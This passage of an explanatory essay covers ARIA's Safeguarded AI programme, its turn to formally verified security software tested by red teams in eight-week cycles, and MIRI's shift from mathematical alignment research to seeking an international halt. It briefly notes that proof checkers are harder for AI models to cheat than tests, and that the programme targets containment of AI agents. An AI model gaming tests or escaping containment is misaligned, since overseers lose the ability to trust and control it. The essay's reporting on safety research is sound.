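ARIA moved the £18 million to its toolkit, which it now wants fleets of AI agents to use, whereas today's proof software was written for people. In *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 update of the thesis, Ammann describes a database that lets many agents work on a proof in parallel and stores a theorem only if its proof passes a check. She compares the ambition with the relational model of 1970, the idea behind most of today's databases. Dalrymple expects AI companies to train their models with the tools as well, and points out that a proof checker is much harder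 to cheat than a set of tests.

Ammann acknowledges that how much AI agents can help ARIA still depends on how aligned and reliable the agents are, and she lists as an open question whether leading models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030. Because a proof checker can't catch a wrong specification, part of the toolkit is meant to help people audit the specifications and assumptions that agents draft.

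### Giving up on gatekeepers for everyone

ARIA next cancelled the second phase of its applications work, which would have taken the gatekeeper idea further into practice. The first phase had funded nine teams, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply chain workers and built mathematical models of their work. The first-phase projects could still finish as planned.

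ARIA gives the reason on its *Safeguarded AI* programme page. It had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chatbot. This made most sense if companies might keep the riskiest models from the public, but ARIA thinks events have falsified that hypothesis. A gatekeeper in a drug company's supply chain doesn't protect against a dangerous model that anyone can use elsewhere.

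Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers is now less likely to come in time. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI, which doesn't require every country to take part. Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became its technical adviser. ARIA says the core mission is unchanged, and it kept its contracts for the toolkit.

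### The turn to cybersecurity

The new applications work began in May 2026 with ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), which offered £20 million for verified security software. ARIA stresses how urgent the need for such software has become. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

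ARIA argues that defenders can have the advantage in what it calls pure cyber, meaning attacks that consist only of sending bits to a machine. Such an attacker needs code that does something its designers didn't intend. If a proof shows that the code does only what its specification allows, and the specification is right, the attacker has no such behavior to exploit. The definition excludes attacks that rely on employees handing over passwords, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers or physical leaks.

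ARIA attributes 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks to pure cyber attacks and values a robust solution at £1 trillion a year or more. That figure is too high if attackers who can't break the code trick employees instead. It is also the value of a complete solution, which the call's £20 million can't buy. But if the verified components prevented even a thousandth of that loss, they would save £1 billion a year, or 50 times the cost of the call.

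The funded teams work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building a component and proving it secure. An independent team, which has been able to watch the whole process, then attacks the component for a week. In the last week, everyone reviews the results and chooses a new target. ARIA wants the attacks because they can reveal false premises behind a correct proof.

The budgets also reflect how ARIA expects AI to change the work. A typical team has two to four people and £2.5–3.5 million, of which it may spend an average of £200,000 per cycle on computing. About eight cycles fit into the planned 15 months, so computing could take up £1.6 million, roughly half the budget, whereas the original proof of seL4 required mainly human labour.

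By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, at least one more than it had planned. According to ARIA, their targets range from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. It also kept the call open to further teams, with quarterly reviews after an initial deadline that Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives as 31 October. The first projects were due to start on 1 September, so the first attacks would have been due in mid-October. In December ARIA was still promising on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page to announce the successful teams "in the coming months", so it is too early to judge the method by its results.

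### Did ARIA lose faith in proofs?

ARIA dropped the machine-learning team mainly because others would probably do much of that work anyway, and the gatekeepers mainly because too few people would adopt them in time. Neither reason was that proofs had turned out to be impossible, and ARIA's estimate of what AI can prove went up. Dalrymple also expects AI to change society sooner than he used to, so he prefers information technology, where a project can show results faster than on a power grid.

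Feasibility did, however, influence what ARIA chose instead. Ammann picks cybersecurity first partly because she sees "unusually strong potential" there, and the call describes the attack surface as bounded and, in principle, fully knowable. That isn't true of a clinical trial or a conversation. ARIA also has direct experience of verified software surviving attacks through its new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, who led DARPA's HACMS programme. ARIA has now moved, for its own reasons, to verified software, which several sceptics of guaranteed safe AI had considered the most useful part of that approach.

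The change leaves two of Dalrymple's three claims without the tests he planned. The machine-learning team was supposed to show that a certified controller can compete with an uncertified one, and the later applications were supposed to show that organisations would use one. The programme has provided little evidence on whether such systems can compete. ARIA still hopes to work on grids, transport and medical devices as the tools mature, but the programme ends in 2027.

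### MIRI's mathematics and its funder

MIRI has changed course more radically. A decade ago it was the main centre for mathematical research on idealised agents, including the work on Löb's theorem and logical induction. In a 2014 research agenda, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein asked how a highly reliable agent should reason about a world it is part of, make decisions and trust its successors. They wanted a theory good enough to keep basic confusions out of a real design, though they didn't expect engineers to run the idealised agents directly.

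Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, reviewed this research in 2016 with help from its technical advisers and outside academics. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of AI compared with other research it could fund. It still gave MIRI $500,000, partly because MIRI had drawn attention to those risks when few others did.

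The review raised two doubts, about how fast MIRI was solving its problems and about whether the solutions would help. Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, focused on the second in a 2017 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He tentatively gave the work a 25% chance of applying to advanced AI, even if MIRI solved every problem on its agenda. The work seemed to need a complete mathematical description of how a system reasons, which the system's builders might never have. Dewey was more hopeful about training AI to reason by learning from people, but he thought well of MIRI's staff and didn't want the work to stop.

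MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to doubts of this kind in a 2018 dialogue set in a world that builds rockets but has no calculus. Its mathematicians study a cannonball fired so fast that it circles the Earth forever. Critics object that nobody will launch a real rocket from a cannon. The mathematicians answer that people who can't aim the cannonball, even in an idealised case, have no hope of aiming a rocket at the Moon.

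The analogy explains why an unrealistic model can be useful, but it assumes that there is a theory of minds as simple as the theory of gravity, which Dewey doubted. Since then, companies have built very capable AI without solving MIRI's problems, mostly by training on human text, which is closer to the approach Dewey preferred. This supports his view of how people would build advanced AI, but it doesn't settle whether they can make it pursue the goals they intend.

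Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI in October 2017, granting $3.75 million over three years. One reason was that an outstanding machine-learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very positively. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical on balance, but found it much easier to believe that MIRI's research had a real chance of proving extremely valuable. It had also funded several other groups by then, so a large grant looked less like an endorsement of MIRI's approach over all others. It recommended further grants of about $2.7 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020.

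Meanwhile, MIRI was losing confidence in its own research. It had started new projects in 2017 and kept most of the results private. At the end of 2020 Soares wrote that this effort had largely failed and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. In January 2024 MIRI's main goal became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that politicians and the public had become much more willing to discuss the danger since the release of ChatGPT. MIRI's mathematical research team left later that year.

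MIRI didn't conclude that alignment is impossible. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence within months. In his view, today's researchers have no such textbook and not enough time to write it. In the bell-curve model's hardest case, 10% more research adds about 0.02 percentage points to the chance of success. A political campaign would match that if it had a one in 5,000 chance of bringing about a lasting halt. This is a low threshold, but nobody can measure whether MIRI's campaign meets it.

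ARIA and MIRI have moved in opposite directions. ARIA lost hope in a timely international agreement and put its money into technology. MIRI now works for an international agreement, having lost hope in its technical research. They could both be right, because they have different agreements in mind. ARIA needed the world to adopt a method that nobody had yet demonstrated. MIRI wants the world to stop developing advanced AI, which needs no new method but would require countries to give up far more.

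### How much of the field works on guarantees?

Stephen McAleese counted about 600 people in technical AI safety research in 2025. ARIA's list of *Safeguarded AI* theory projects had 22 entries in August 2026, 15 active and seven closed. If the active projects and the eight cybersecurity projects have three people each, that makes about 70 people, equal to 12% of McAleese's figure. The share could be higher, because other organisations such as LawZero also work on guarantees. But many of ARIA's theorists are mathematicians who probably wouldn't be included in a count of AI safety researchers, and much of the cybersecurity work is about ordinary software, so the share working on proofs about AI models themselves is likely to be much smaller.

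ARIA's budget averages about £15 million a year. For comparison, Open Philanthropy offered $40 million in February 2025 for technical safety research in 21 areas. Two of them, headed "trust from first principles", were about theories that predict how a model will behave, and none was formal verification. The field is so small that when ARIA moved its money towards software, research on certified AI controllers for the physical world lost what may have been its largest source of new funding. That research is probably more neglected now than it would have been under the 2024 plan.
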